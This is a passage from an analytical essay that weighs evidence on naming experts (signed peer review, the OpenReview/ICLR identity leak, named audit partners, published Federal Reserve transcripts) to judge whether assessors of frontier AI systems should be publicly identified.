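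The effect on recommendations was larger. Signing multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection by 0.56 (0.33 to 0.94). If 48% of anonymous reviewers recommend rejection, as in the 1999 trial, about 34% of reviewers who sign would do so, with a plausible range of 23% to 46%. Results varied between trials more than chance would explain, so the average may not describe any particular journal well. Even so, the evidence that signing makes reviewers less likely to recommend rejection is at least as strong as the evidence that it usefully improves the quality of reviews.

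Later syntheses have added little on this point. *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025), a review of research on open scientific practices, found eight articles on how open identities affect review quality and described the effects as neutral to positive. Its randomised evidence includes the *BMJ* and psychiatry trials, so it offers limited independent support.

Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, examined 52 experiments in working peer review systems, published up to 2025. He concludes that interventions often change how reviewers behave without much affecting their judgements, and that who the reviewers are and what they know matter most. For example, Bruce and colleagues report that in two trials at a Spanish medical journal, adding a statistician to the reviewers improved the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98). This figure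 isn't directly comparable with the one for signing, because it measures the quality of the finished paper rather than the review. But it suggests that an editor might gain more from choosing a reviewer with the right skills than from printing the reviewer's name.

A more recent trial, *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024), studied online discussions at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Reviewers could see each other's names in some discussions but not in others. When names were visible, final decisions were closer to the senior reviewers' opinions, but the reviewers were no more polite. Neither the authors who had submitted papers nor the public saw the names, so the trial did not test the effect of publishing them. It does suggest that an assessment team might hear more from its junior members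 if they could comment anonymously before the team settled on its findings.

### What equal quality scores reveal about candor

Supporters of open review have found the quality scores reassuring. Godlee worked on three of the *BMJ* trials and by 2002 was at BioMed Central, a publisher that posts signed reviews online. She argued that signing does no important harm to the usefulness of reviewers' comments. She also acknowledged that people who want open review for ethical reasons will stress the lack of harm, while sceptics will stress refusals, milder recommendations and longer reviewing times. The results can support either side, depending on whether signed or anonymous review is the practice that needs justifying.

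The trials make it unlikely that signing causes a general collapse in the quality of reviews at a large medical journal. The editors who scored the reviews would probably have noticed if frightened reviewers had stopped discussing a paper's methods or had filled their reports with vague praise. The trials are also evidence against the idea that signing makes reviewers much more thorough.

The trials' quality scores are far less informative about suppressed criticism. In the 1999 trial, editors gave reviews that recommended rejection an average score of 3.04 and reviews that recommended publication 3.14, a difference that was not significant. This is appropriate for a measure of quality, since a good review can reach either verdict. But a reviewer could therefore soften a recommendation from "reject" to "revise" without lowering the score, as long as the report remained detailed and well argued.

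An average score can also hide serious omissions. Suppose one signed reviewer in ten leaves out a damaging objection, and the review loses one point on each of three items as a result. Each of those reviews would score 0.43 points lower, but the average for all signed reviews would fall by only 0.04. The 1999 trial could not have detected so small a fall, because its results were compatible with anything from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.19. Even if 28% of signed reviewers had left out such an objection, the change in the average would still have been within that range. If being named also made reviewers more careful about everything else, the average might not have fallen at all.

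This might be tolerable for a journal, because an editor usually has a second review and can reject a paper that both reviewers want to publish. An AI assessment may depend on a single finding, such as a safeguard that fails under a particular attack, and perhaps nobody else has the access needed to discover it. The public could be worse off with ten thorough reports, one of which omits such a finding, than with ten rougher reports that omit none.

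The drop in rejections is better evidence of lost candor, although it could also mean that anonymous reviewers are too harsh. Bruce and colleagues found no trial that could settle which explanation is right by comparing reviewers' recommendations with the quality of the published study. The planted-error trial comes closest because its paper had known flaws. Signing made no significant difference to reviewers' advice in that trial, but the average reviewer had commented on only two of the eight flaws and so had little criticism to withhold.

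The reviewers also had much less to lose than an AI assessor who depends on a developer for access and future contracts. They were advising an editor, and an author who resented the advice had few ways to hurt them. The *BMJ* set up a confidential system for reporting harm from open review and received one report in nearly five years. The absence of a large effect on *BMJ* reviewers is therefore only limited reassurance about naming AI assessors. The benefits of naming might also be larger in AI, if the assessor's reputation with the public is worth more than a journal reviewer's.

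Journals could measure candor more directly by asking each reviewer for a private verdict and comparing it with the reviewer's report. If signed reports were consistently milder than the private verdicts, and unsigned reports were not, it would be hard to argue that signing had merely corrected excessive harshness. The *BMJ* collected both documents from most reviewers in its 2010 trial, but the published analysis compares recommendations and quality scores between the two groups. It does not compare each reviewer's recommendation with the severity of their own report.

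## Journals and conferences that revealed reviewers' names

The randomised trials tested signed reviews for limited periods, mostly on reviewers who had agreed to take part. Some journals and conferences have published reviews or named reviewers for years, on many thousands of papers. Their records cover far more people than the trials but are harder to interpret, because journals chose whether to adopt the practice, and reviewers chose whether to accept invitations and sometimes whether to sign.

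### Published reviews with optional names

In November 2014 five Elsevier journals took part in a pilot, begun by one of them in 2012, in which they published the reviewers' reports on accepted papers. Reviewers could not opt out of publication, but they could decide after finishing a review whether to sign it. Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, analysed 18,525 reviews from before and during the pilot and checked the results against five similar Elsevier journals outside the pilot.

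Reviewers accepted 43.6% of invitations before the pilot and 30.9% during it. But the rate also fell at the comparison journals, and it may already have been falling as editors sent out more invitations. After allowing for this trend, Bravo and colleagues found that publication had no significant effect on willingness to review, on recommendations or on how long reviews took.

These results do not rule out a modest effect. For female professors, the reference group in the statistical model, the estimates are consistent with anything from 15% lower to 13% higher odds of accepting an invitation. If their acceptance rate would otherwise have been 36%, it would be between about 32% and 39%. Their odds of making a more favourable recommendation may have fallen by as much as 19% or risen by as much as 30%. In the pooled medical trials, signing raised the odds of recommending something other than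 rejection by about 79%. Professors therefore seem to soften their verdicts less when only the report is published than when it is published with their names, although the journals and methods differed too much for a firm comparison.

Unlike other reviewers, those with neither a doctorate nor a professorship had roughly double the odds of making a more favourable recommendation during the pilot, about as large a change as signing produced in the trials. They may have feared that authors would recognise them. But this group also became more willing to review, so the pilot may instead have attracted more generous people.

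Tone hardly changed, but the measure was crude. Software scored each report using a list of about 2,900 words common in product reviews, and it could easily have missed a polite but severe criticism of a paper's methods.

Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to put their names on their published reports, and these reviewers had recommended acceptance or minor changes noticeably more often than the rest. Bravo and colleagues think self-selection probably explains the difference, because reviewers decided whether to be named after writing their reviews, and those who had written favorable ones were more willing to let the author know who they were. The Publication Plan (2022), a website about scientific publishing, reports that reviewers who chose to sign at the journal *PeerJ* were also more positive.

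Optional naming can be far more popular than it was at Elsevier. According to The Publication Plan, 80% of articles in *Nature* named at least one reviewer. The share of reviewers who agreed to be named could be much lower. If each paper had three reviewers who decided independently, only 42% of reviewers would have to agree for 80% of papers to name at least one. At Elsevier's rate of 8.1%, about 22% of papers would. *Nature*'s offer was also more attractive, because it credited reviewers on a successful paper without necessarily publishing their reports.

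If AI assessors could decide whether to sign after seeing their results, the signed assessments would probably be more favorable to developers than the unsigned ones. Readers who gave more weight to signed assessments would then form too favorable an impression, even if every assessor was honest.

### *Nature* and the AI conferences

*Nature* now publishes reviewers' reports and authors' replies for the research papers it accepts, but it names reviewers only if they want to be named. Springer Nature's *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025) announced that the policy would apply to papers submitted from 16 June 2025. From 2020 until then, authors had decided whether to release the reports and replies.

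Under the old policy, authors with flattering reviews had more reason to release them. *Nature* has removed that source of selection by publishing the reviews of every newly submitted paper it accepts. Reviews of rejected papers, which presumably contain the harshest criticism, remain private. Springer Nature describes the preceding trial as successful, but the announcement gives no figures on refusals or on how critical the reviews were.

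Readers can judge the criticism in a published review and see whether the authors answered it, even if the review is unsigned. In *Survey on open peer review* (Ross-Hellauer, Deppe and Schmidt, 2017), about three in five respondents expected published reports to improve the quality of reviews, and almost two in three thought the reports gave readers useful information. The *BMJ*'s 2010 trial found no improvement in quality.

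Large AI conferences also publish unsigned reviews. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) releases the reviews of every paper, while NeurIPS, another leading conference, releases those of accepted papers and lets authors decide for rejected ones. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, used an AI model to grade 4,244 reviews from the two conferences. ICLR's 2023 reviews scored about 6.5% higher for correctness and 2.2% higher for completeness than NeurIPS's 2022 reviews, with no significant difference in how well reviewers backed up their criticisms. The conferences had different reviewers, papers and instructions, so ICLR's greater openness may not be the cause.

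Leaving the name off a public review does not guarantee anonymity. Wang and Luo (2026) showed in *ECHO* that software can often link an unsigned review to its writer's other work.

### Journals that require names

The *BMJ*'s editors regard their policy of signed review as a success. One of them recalls in *Is open peer review the fairest system?* that in 1989 editors often had to cut the useful passages out of a report with scissors, because the whole was too rude or destructive to send to the author. By 2010, after a decade of signing, the journal had heard of no serious harm from the policy, and reviewers were generally writing detailed, constructive comments. Trish Groves, then the journal's deputy editor, told a meeting covered in Science Editor's *Annual Meeting Reports* that reviewers had not "run for the hills" as sceptics had expected. Groves and Loder (2014) announced in *Prepublication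 histories and open peer review at The BMJ* that the journal would also publish the reviews and authors' responses for all its research articles.

The editors' experience covers more reviews than any trial, but they had no unsigned reviews for comparison. The 2010 commentary also goes too far in citing the psychiatry trial as proof that signing can work in a specialist field, because reviewers who signed in that trial recommended rejection only about half as often as anonymous reviewers.

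The commentary suggests that signing may have worked at the *BMJ* because its editors tell everyone that editors, not reviewers, make the decisions, and because a general journal does not depend on the goodwill of a single specialty. Neither condition holds for most AI assessors. Other journals were more cautious. *PLoS Medicine* at first expected reviewers to sign or explain why not, but in 2007 it began to grant any request for anonymity.

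F1000Research, a publishing platform, publishes a paper first and then invites reviewers, whose signed reports go online as they arrive. Each reviewer approves the paper, approves it with reservations or does not approve it. Thelwall, Weigert and colleagues (2019), in *Does the use of open, non-anonymous peer review in scholarly publishing introduce bias?*, studied the reviews of papers published between 2012 and 2019. Reviewers approved the paper outright in 59% of 5,821 reviews and did not approve it in 6%. That alone doesn't show that they were timid, because editors had already rejected about a third of submissions for breaking the platform's rules.

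Thelwall and colleagues looked for signs that reviewers were lenient towards authors from their own country, whom they are more likely to know or meet. They scored the first review of each paper from 1 (not approved) to 3 (approved) and compared reviewers from the first author's country with reviewers from elsewhere:

| First author's country | Papers | Average score from same-country reviewers | Average score from other reviewers |
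|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 737 | 2.53 | 2.50 |
| United Kingdom | 312 | 2.68 | 2.51 |
| India | 110 | 2.63 | 2.19 |
| Canada | 104 | 2.38 | 2.57 |
| Germany | 99 | 2.53 | 2.62 |
| Egypt | 29 | 3.00 | 2.29 |

Thelwall and colleagues write that reviewers favoured compatriots in 16 of the 20 countries with the most papers. But their published averages show this in 14 countries, the reverse in four and no difference in one, and Belgium had no same-country reviewers. If there were no real tendency, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Only Egypt's difference was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. All 15 Egyptian first reviewers approved their compatriots' papers, most of which were about dentistry, and in two cases a foreign reviewer gave good reasons not to pass the paper.

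This is consistent with the trials, in which signing softened recommendations most clearly in smaller research communities. But F1000Research has no anonymous reviews for comparison, and its reviewers know who the authors are, so they might favour compatriots just as much if they reviewed anonymously. Differences in subject could also explain some of the pattern. Thelwall and colleagues call their findings tentative and say that only a randomised trial could settle the matter. Three of the five researchers worked for F1000, but Thelwall did not, and carried out the analysis independently.

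The public record may also be missing some negative reviews. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that some reviewers may decline an invitation rather than publish a negative review of an acquaintance's paper. Reviews that withheld approval appeared on average 49 days after the paper, compared with 24 days for approvals. The delay could mean that editors had trouble finding anyone willing to sign a negative review, but weak or controversial papers may also take longer to review.

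Later reviewers at F1000Research can read earlier signed reports, so its reviews can also be used to test for herding. Reviewers who mentioned an earlier report were no more likely to agree with it than other reviewers were. Agreement was slightly lower when the earlier report had been online for longer, giving the next reviewer more time to read it. Both results count against the prediction that later experts echo earlier ones, but they don't refute it, because difficult papers both divide reviewers and take longer to review, and a reviewer may copy a verdict without mentioning the earlier report. In the randomised trial of reviewers' discussions at an AI conference, however, reviewers deferred more to senior reviewers when names were visible.

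Who chooses a reviewer may matter more than whether the reviewer is named. Researchers have compared reviewers suggested by authors with reviewers found by editors, at BioMed Central journals with signed review and with single-blind review. Both groups wrote reports of similar quality, but the reviewers whom authors suggested were more likely to recommend acceptance under both systems. Reviewers were not assigned at random, so authors with strong papers may have been more likely to suggest names. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that naming an AI assessor would offset a developer's freedom to choose a sympathetic one.

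An author's reputation can also influence reviewers. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that at ICLR in 2026, authors with higher standing had a slightly larger ratings advantage when an early public version of their paper had revealed who they were. AI assessors nearly always know which developer they are assessing.

### Who fears exposure

Rao and colleagues surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers from ICLR 2025 and received 2,385 complete responses. About a third of reviewers were afraid that someone could identify them if a conference published their unsigned reviews, and about 45% were not. A survey after the first ICLR, in 2013, found that 84% considered it important that their own reviews were anonymous.

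Fear did not clearly vary with seniority. PhD students, who have the most to lose from an angry professor, were not noticeably more worried than professors. Personality or experience may matter more, since respondents who were comfortable commenting publicly on papers under their own names worried much less. Only 24% of respondents were comfortable doing so, while 44% would comment only anonymously and 32% were not comfortable commenting at all.

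The Elsevier data differ slightly, in that the reviewers with the least academic standing made more favourable recommendations during the pilot. The two findings are compatible if junior reviewers are no more afraid than others but react more strongly to fear. Neither dataset is conclusive. Bravo and colleagues counted full, associate and assistant professors together, so their figures can't show whether a professor without a permanent post behaves differently from an eminent one.

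Reviewers who feared exposure were more likely to say they softened their criticism when reviews were published. Most reviewers in Rao and colleagues' survey said they were equally critical whether or not a conference published its reviews, while 12% said publication made them more critical and 6% said it made them less critical. Among those who strongly agreed that they feared exposure, 17% said they were more critical and 26% said they were less critical. Some explained that they wanted to avoid public fights or feared retaliation. Overall, publishing reviews without names seems to make reviewers slightly more critical. If conferences published the names too, all reviewers would face the exposure that now worries a third of them.

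Respondents were describing their own behaviour, and few reviewers would admit to softening their criticism. The survey also went only to people who had taken part in a conference that publishes its reviews, so it missed anyone the policy had deterred from taking part. Not all respondents wanted more protection, and of the 494 who added comments at the end, 61 proposed naming all reviewers or at least those who most seriously broke the rules.

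### The OpenReview leak

A third of the reviewers in the survey, which closed in September 2025, had worried about their names being exposed. On 27 November that year, a fault in the profile search of OpenReview, the platform many AI conferences use for reviewing, let people retrieve names without authorisation. OpenReview confirmed in a statement, quoted in Atoms' *The OpenReview / ICLR 2026 Identity Leak* (2025), that the fault revealed reviewers, authors and area chairs "across venues". Area chairs oversee a paper's reviewers and recommend whether to accept it.

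OpenReview fixed the fault about an hour after ICLR reported it, but by then someone had collected the names linked to more than 10,000 ICLR papers, which the organisers said were 45% of the conference's papers. The data soon circulated online. Early the next morning the organisers found that one person had posted public comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. They also heard that people might have been exploiting the fault since 11 November, while reviewers were still discussing the papers with authors and could change their scores.

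Reviewers came under pressure at once. ICLR found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes, and it received reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. In a retrospective, ICLR said reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores and many of the cases involved people from outside its community. Strangers could put the same kinds of pressure on AI assessors who were publicly named.

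The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers but decided this would create too much work. They froze the discussions, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion period, and gave each paper a new area chair whose name had not leaked. The new area chairs had to use the original reviews and the interrupted discussions to work out what the outcome would have been. ICLR also banned the person who had spread the names and rejected papers by members who had tried to collude or had harassed others.

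ICLR reports that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to that in earlier years, and takes this as a sign that its response worked. We can't tell from this similarity how far the pressure had moved scores, because the organisers had discarded the changes. ICLR's accounts also don't include the number of its 18,054 reviewers who received threats or bribes, so nobody can calculate a rate of retaliation from them.

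Unlike the evidence from the *BMJ* and F1000Research, the ICLR leak includes reviewers who would never have agreed to sign. But they had written their reviews expecting anonymity, and someone maliciously exposed their names while papers were competing for places at a prestigious conference. The *BMJ*'s experience suggests that a journal that tells reviewers in advance that it will name them should expect less trouble.

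Other conferences responded by defending anonymity. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* called any use or sharing of the leaked names a serious violation, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) warned that offenders could be banned for several years. In *To Our Reviewers* (2025), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) promised free registration to more of its best reviewers and doubled its donation to OpenReview, partly to pay for security audits.

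The timing of the leak made a large difference. ACL Rolling Review organises reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, and nearly all its reviews were already final. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that the leak could have influenced only a few late reviews. The organisers replaced the exposed chairs who had yet to make recommendations on nine papers, although they had no evidence that the authors had looked up the names. They also promised new reviewers for resubmitted papers whose earlier reviewers' names had leaked, so that those reviewers would not have to judge the same authors again. An AI assessor who examines successive models for the same developer routinely faces that situation.

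## Named auditors and central bankers

Company auditors work under conditions closer to an AI assessor's than journal reviewers do. Reviewers advise an editor, and the authors they criticise don't pay them. The company whose accounts auditors check pays their fee, knows who they are and can replace them, and outsiders depend on their opinion because they can't inspect the books themselves. Accounting firms in Britain and the United States used to sign audit reports in the firm's name alone. Both countries now make them disclose the person in charge, and researchers have compared audits before and after the change. The committee that sets American interest rates provides a different test, because its members learned in 1993 that the public would one day read what each of them had said in its private meetings.

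### The British signature and the American form

In a large audit, a partner in the accounting firm leads the team and has primary responsibility for the work. A 2006 EU directive required this partner to sign the audit report. Britain, then a member state, put the requirement into the *Companies Act 2006*, and it applied to financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Under section 503, the partner, whom the Act calls the senior statutory auditor, signs in their own name on the firm's behalf. Section 505 requires every copy of the report that the company publishes to name both the partner and the firm. Signing puts the partner's reputation at stake, but under section 504 it exposes them to no civil liability that they would not otherwise face.

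The United States settled on something weaker than a personal signature. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, suggested a signature in 2009 and later proposed a sentence in the report naming the partner. Accounting firms objected that this would expose partners to lawsuits and give investors the false impression that one person had done the team's work. Under the final version, Rule 3211, partners still sign only the firm's name. The firm names the partner on a separate document, Form AP, normally within 35 days of the report's first appearance in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016) says the forms go into a searchable public database. Each partner has an identification number, so investors can follow one person's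 record across clients and firms. The rule has applied to partners since 31 January 2017.

The PCAOB argued that audits by the same firm vary in quality, and that its own staff already used partners' histories when choosing which audits to inspect. It also said that the audit committee of a large company's board often interviews several candidates before a new partner takes over. The company therefore knows the partner's name long before it is published, so disclosure mainly informs investors. An AI developer, likewise, usually knows its assessor's name. Some opponents predicted that partners with public reputations to protect would turn down the most difficult audits. The PCAOB replied that investors, like other clients of skilled professionals, would choose better if they knew more about the people doing the work.

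### Audit quality and fees

Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs that managers manipulated the accounts and the auditor let them. The usual sign is a high level of discretionary accruals. Accruals are the parts of reported profit that rest on accounting judgements, such as how many customers will pay, rather than on cash that has changed hands. A statistical model predicts a normal level of accruals for each company, and researchers treat large departures from it as suspect.

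*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compares British companies before and after the signature rule, and with similar companies in the United States and other European countries. After the rule, discretionary accruals fell, companies were less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target, auditors issued more qualified reports, which express a reservation about the accounts, and audit fees rose. In one of the international comparisons, British discretionary accruals fell by about 4.1% of assets relative to the other companies, a large effect.

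Chan Li then studied the American rule with other colleagues, and the results were much less encouraging. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the first audits under Rule 3211 with two other groups. The first was companies that had already named the partner at their annual shareholder meeting and put the record online. Among the 1,500 companies in a broad American share index, 218 kept their meeting records online in 2016, and 167 of those named the partner. The second group was companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect. If naming improves audits, quality should have risen more among the newly named partners than in either group.

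The table shows how much more each measure changed for the newly named partners, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Most of the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Against partners already named | Against companies reporting just before the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals, as a share of assets | −0.3 points (−1.9 to 1.4) | 0.0 points (−1.4 to 1.4) |
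| Apparently wrong opinions on internal controls | +1.7 points (−0.5 to 3.9) | −1.9 points (−6.0 to 2.2) |
| Audit fees | +4.7% (1.5 to 8.0) | −0.9% (−3.0 to 1.3) |

The accrual results rule out an average improvement even half as large as the British one. The fee results conflict, and a third comparison, with British companies, showed no significant change in fees or quality.

The figures for internal controls are less conclusive than they look. Auditors of larger American companies must say whether the company's safeguards against accounting errors have a serious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues used a model to pick out the tenth of companies most likely to have one, and counted an opinion as wrong if it differed from the model's classification. By this crude standard, 8.3% of opinions were wrong in the year before the rule. The second comparison does not rule out a fall of six points,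 which would remove most of these errors. The researchers point out that none of their intervals includes an effect larger than a third of a standard deviation, but when errors are rare, a smaller effect can still be valuable.

Cunningham and colleagues found no significant change in eight of their nine measures of quality. On the ninth, companies appeared to start reporting bad news in their earnings sooner. This result held in both comparisons, and in the first it was too strong to dismiss as chance from testing nine measures, although accounting researchers disagree about whether this measure works. Discretionary accruals also fell among companies with acknowledged weaknesses in their controls, by 7% to 9% of assets relative to the comparison groups. The study tested many subgroups, so some of these findings could be due to chance. If the fall in accruals is real, naming auditors helps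 most at companies where they have the most problems to find.

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, judged the same rule more favourably, finding that audit quality and fees rose and audits finished sooner in its first year. But they mainly compared one year with the next. Cunningham and colleagues got some similar results that way, and most of these disappeared once they accounted for changes at other companies.

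### Why the British and American results differ

The legal setting may explain part of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues note that Britain did not allow class actions by shareholders, so a signature could add more pressure there than in the United States, where partners already faced lawsuits and penalties from the PCAOB. The form of disclosure may matter too, since a British partner signs the report, whereas an American partner's name appears on a regulator's website some weeks later. The PCAOB's original proposal stressed the psychological effect of signing, but the final rule dropped the signature.

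Dutch experience counts against both explanations. Partners in the Netherlands had no tradition of signing before the EU directive required it. They then signed the report itself, in a legal setting similar to Britain's, but *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial change in audit quality.

The British improvement may also be less certain than it first appeared. The rule applied to years ending in April 2009 or later, so the year before it included the worst of the financial crisis, and foreign companies are a good comparison only if the crisis affected them in the same way. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compared British companies with those in four European markets that had adopted signatures earlier, and its results were the opposite of Carcello and Li's. Discretionary accruals rose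 after the British rule, and so did "real" earnings management, in which managers change business decisions, such as postponing research spending, to improve the year's profit. Liu's *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information* (2017) supports Carcello and Li, finding that British financial analysts were better informed after the rule, partly because of better audits. The evidence for an improvement is weak, because the direction of the effect depends on which countries researchers compare Britain with.

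Naming may also change who audits whom, which would make average effects harder to interpret. Deng, Kim and Ye (2019), in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, use a theoretical model to argue that disclosure can distort the matching of partners to clients. Partners who want to advance their careers may cut their fees sharply, even if naming also makes audits more work. These opposing effects on fees could cancel out in one sample and not in another. An AI assessor might similarly accept poor terms to put their name on a report about a famous model.

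Naming could achieve more in AI than it did in American auditing, because a regulator already inspected American audit partners' work, and AI assessors generally have no equivalent. But auditors also have written standards, and their mistakes often come to light. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues used, companies announced corrections to their accounts an average of 786 days after the start of the period being corrected. An AI assessor who wrongly judges a safeguard adequate may never be corrected, so a public record of names is less useful for telling good assessors from bad ones.

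### More warnings, some of them false

Accruals reflect the company's behaviour more than the auditor's candor. Going-concern warnings, in which an auditor expresses serious doubt that a company can stay in business, measure that candor more directly. Companies usually dislike these warnings because they may scare lenders and customers.

*U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that American auditors issued more of these warnings after Rule 3211, and that more of the warnings were false alarms. Journal reviewers who signed their reviews, by contrast, recommended rejection less often. A likely reason for the difference is that investors forgive an unnecessary warning more easily than silence before a bankruptcy. When that is true, the reputation models predict that a named expert will warn more.

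The timing of the American rule weakens this evidence. A new accounting standard on how managers disclose doubts about a company's survival took effect at about the same time, so Cunningham and colleagues left going-concern warnings out of their study. Carcello and Li's finding that qualified reports increased in Britain is consistent with this evidence, but the increase came just after the crisis, when auditors had more reason to issue them.

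Australia has required the disclosure of audit partners' names since the 1970s. A study by Professor Monroe of the University of New South Wales and three colleagues, described in the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, looked at partners who earned a large share of their fees from a network of companies with directors in common. These partners had about a 3.3% probability of issuing a going-concern warning, compared with 7.3% for less dependent partners. The fees may not be the cause, since the companies may have differed in ways the study could not capture. The comparison was possible only because the researchers could tell which partner audited which company. The result also suggests that publishing partners' names does not by itself free them from commercial pressure, since Australian partners had been named for decades.

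Withholding names can also harm innocent colleagues. A scandal broke in 2017 over the accounting firm KPMG's use of confidential information about the PCAOB's planned inspections of its audits, and KPMG did not disclose which partners were involved. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023) points out that investors then could not tell whether a company's audit partner had left because of the scandal or because American rules require a new partner after a set term.

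### When the law lets a name stay secret

European and British law both make exceptions for auditors who would be in danger if the public knew their names. Under Article 28 of the EU's Audit Directive (EUR-Lex, 2026), a member state may, in exceptional circumstances, let an auditor's signature go undisclosed if making it public could pose an "imminent and significant threat" to someone's safety. The relevant authorities must still know the names. The original 2006 text, *Article 28 Audit reporting*, had this exception in almost the same words. Article 15, in the 2014 wording that EU Monitor reproduces, makes a similar exception for the public register of auditors, but only as far as the threat makes it necessary.

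Britain's version is section 506 of the Companies Act, headed *Circumstances in which names may be omitted* (2024). It differs from the EU text in several ways:

- The danger must be a "serious risk" of violence or intimidation, to the auditor, the partner or anyone else. It need not be imminent.
- The company decides. It must have reasonable grounds and pass a resolution that the name should not appear. The section gives the auditor no power to withhold the name alone.
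- The company may leave out the accounting firm's name as well as the partner's, both from published copies and from the copy it sends to the registrar of companies.
- The company must notify the Secretary of State, a government minister, and give the names of the firm and the partner.

The partner still signs the company's copy of the report, so the company and the minister know who is responsible, but the registrar and the public do not. Section 505 requires the published copy to state that the company has passed such a resolution and notified the minister, so readers can see that a name has been withheld and on what legal ground. A company that publishes a report with neither the names nor this statement commits an offence, as does any officer responsible.

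Neither exception mentions lost contracts or damaged careers, the harms a developer could most easily inflict on an AI assessor. Copying the British procedure unchanged would also let the developer decide whether its assessor stays anonymous.

The PCAOB considered an exception like the EU's but rejected it because American companies had long had to name their financial executives and directors, with no sign that this had put those people at greater risk. That argument assumes that auditors attract no more hostility than executives do. It is of little use for judging the risk to investigators whose subject provokes strong feelings among strangers, as happened to the reviewers exposed by the OpenReview leak.

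### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the part of the US central bank that sets interest rates, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, chairman Alan Greenspan discovered and revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and shortly afterwards agreed to publish those of all future meetings after five years. According to the FOMC, since 1994 staff have lightly edited each transcript and speakers have been able to check it for accuracy.

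In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used this accident to compare what committee members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they knew the transcripts would eventually be published. The members who spoke before 1993 had not agreed to be quoted, so the earlier transcripts avoid the self-selection that affects most studies of signed peer review.

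Greenspan had predicted this effect. He told a congressional committee that FOMC members often tried out half-formed ideas and changed their minds as they argued, and that publication might reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". An AI assessment team arguing over an ambiguous result also needs privacy to try out ideas that may turn out to be wrong.

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) were the first to use the transcripts to test his prediction. They found that members voiced less disagreement with Chairman Greenspan after 1993, and wrote that transparency "deadened the debate" (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?*, 2008). The blog also suggests that Greenspan's greater influence led to the looser monetary policy he favoured, but fewer objections don't show that the decisions would otherwise have been different.

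Hansen and colleagues accept that members became more conformist, but they object to comparing average behaviour before and after 1993. A committee may argue less because changed economic conditions give it less to argue about, and Greenspan's standing with his colleagues may also have grown over time. They therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Both groups faced the same economy and the same chairman, but newer members had more need to build a reputation and should have reacted more strongly to publicity. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) had already found that inexperienced stock analysts stay closer to the consensus than experienced ones do.

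Hansen and colleagues used software to sort the transcripts into topics, and analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. Members first take turns describing the state of the economy, in statements they can prepare in advance. They then discuss what to do about interest rates and have to respond to each other.

| | Newer members, relative to experienced ones, after 1993 |
|---|---|
| Discussion of the economy | Used more figures and covered a wider range of topics |
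| Discussion of interest rates | Interrupted less, covered a narrower range of topics and used less dissenting language |

The first row fits the prediction that visible experts work harder, and the second fits the prediction that they conform. For the committee as a whole, meetings became more scripted and less interactive, and members relied more on numbers.

To weigh the gain against the loss, Hansen and colleagues measured influence with a method modelled on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. A member scored highly if other members later discussed topics that the member had raised. After 1993 newer members became more influential, particularly over what Greenspan talked about. The researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity, and perhaps more. In an earlier summary for general readers, Hansen, McMahon and Prat described the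 committee's debates under the new policy as better informed but sterile.

The influence score is an indirect measure of quality. It shows that colleagues took up what newer members said, but it doesn't measure whether those members were right or whether the committee set better interest rates. Colleagues may also find it easier to pick up themes from a prepared statement than from an improvised remark. The main comparison is between newer and experienced members, so it leaves out any loss of candor that affected both equally. The before-and-after studies would include such a loss but can't separate it from changes in the economy.

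AI assessment is more like auditing than like the Federal Reserve's work in one important respect, because nobody the committee judges pays its members or decides whether to rehire them. Members also knew that the public would not read their words for five years, while an AI assessor may face a reaction on the day a report comes out. Both differences suggest that similar publicity would restrain AI assessors more than it did central bankers.

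The 1993 change also disclosed much more than the names on a finished report. The public already knew who sat on the committee, and the change added a record of what each member said while they were still making up their minds. The loss of dissent is therefore a reason for assessment teams to keep their internal arguments private, but only weak evidence against signing the conclusions. The better preparation, by contrast, came in the part of the meeting most like a written assessment, where each member presented an analysis completed beforehand.

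## Who is named in frontier AI assessments today

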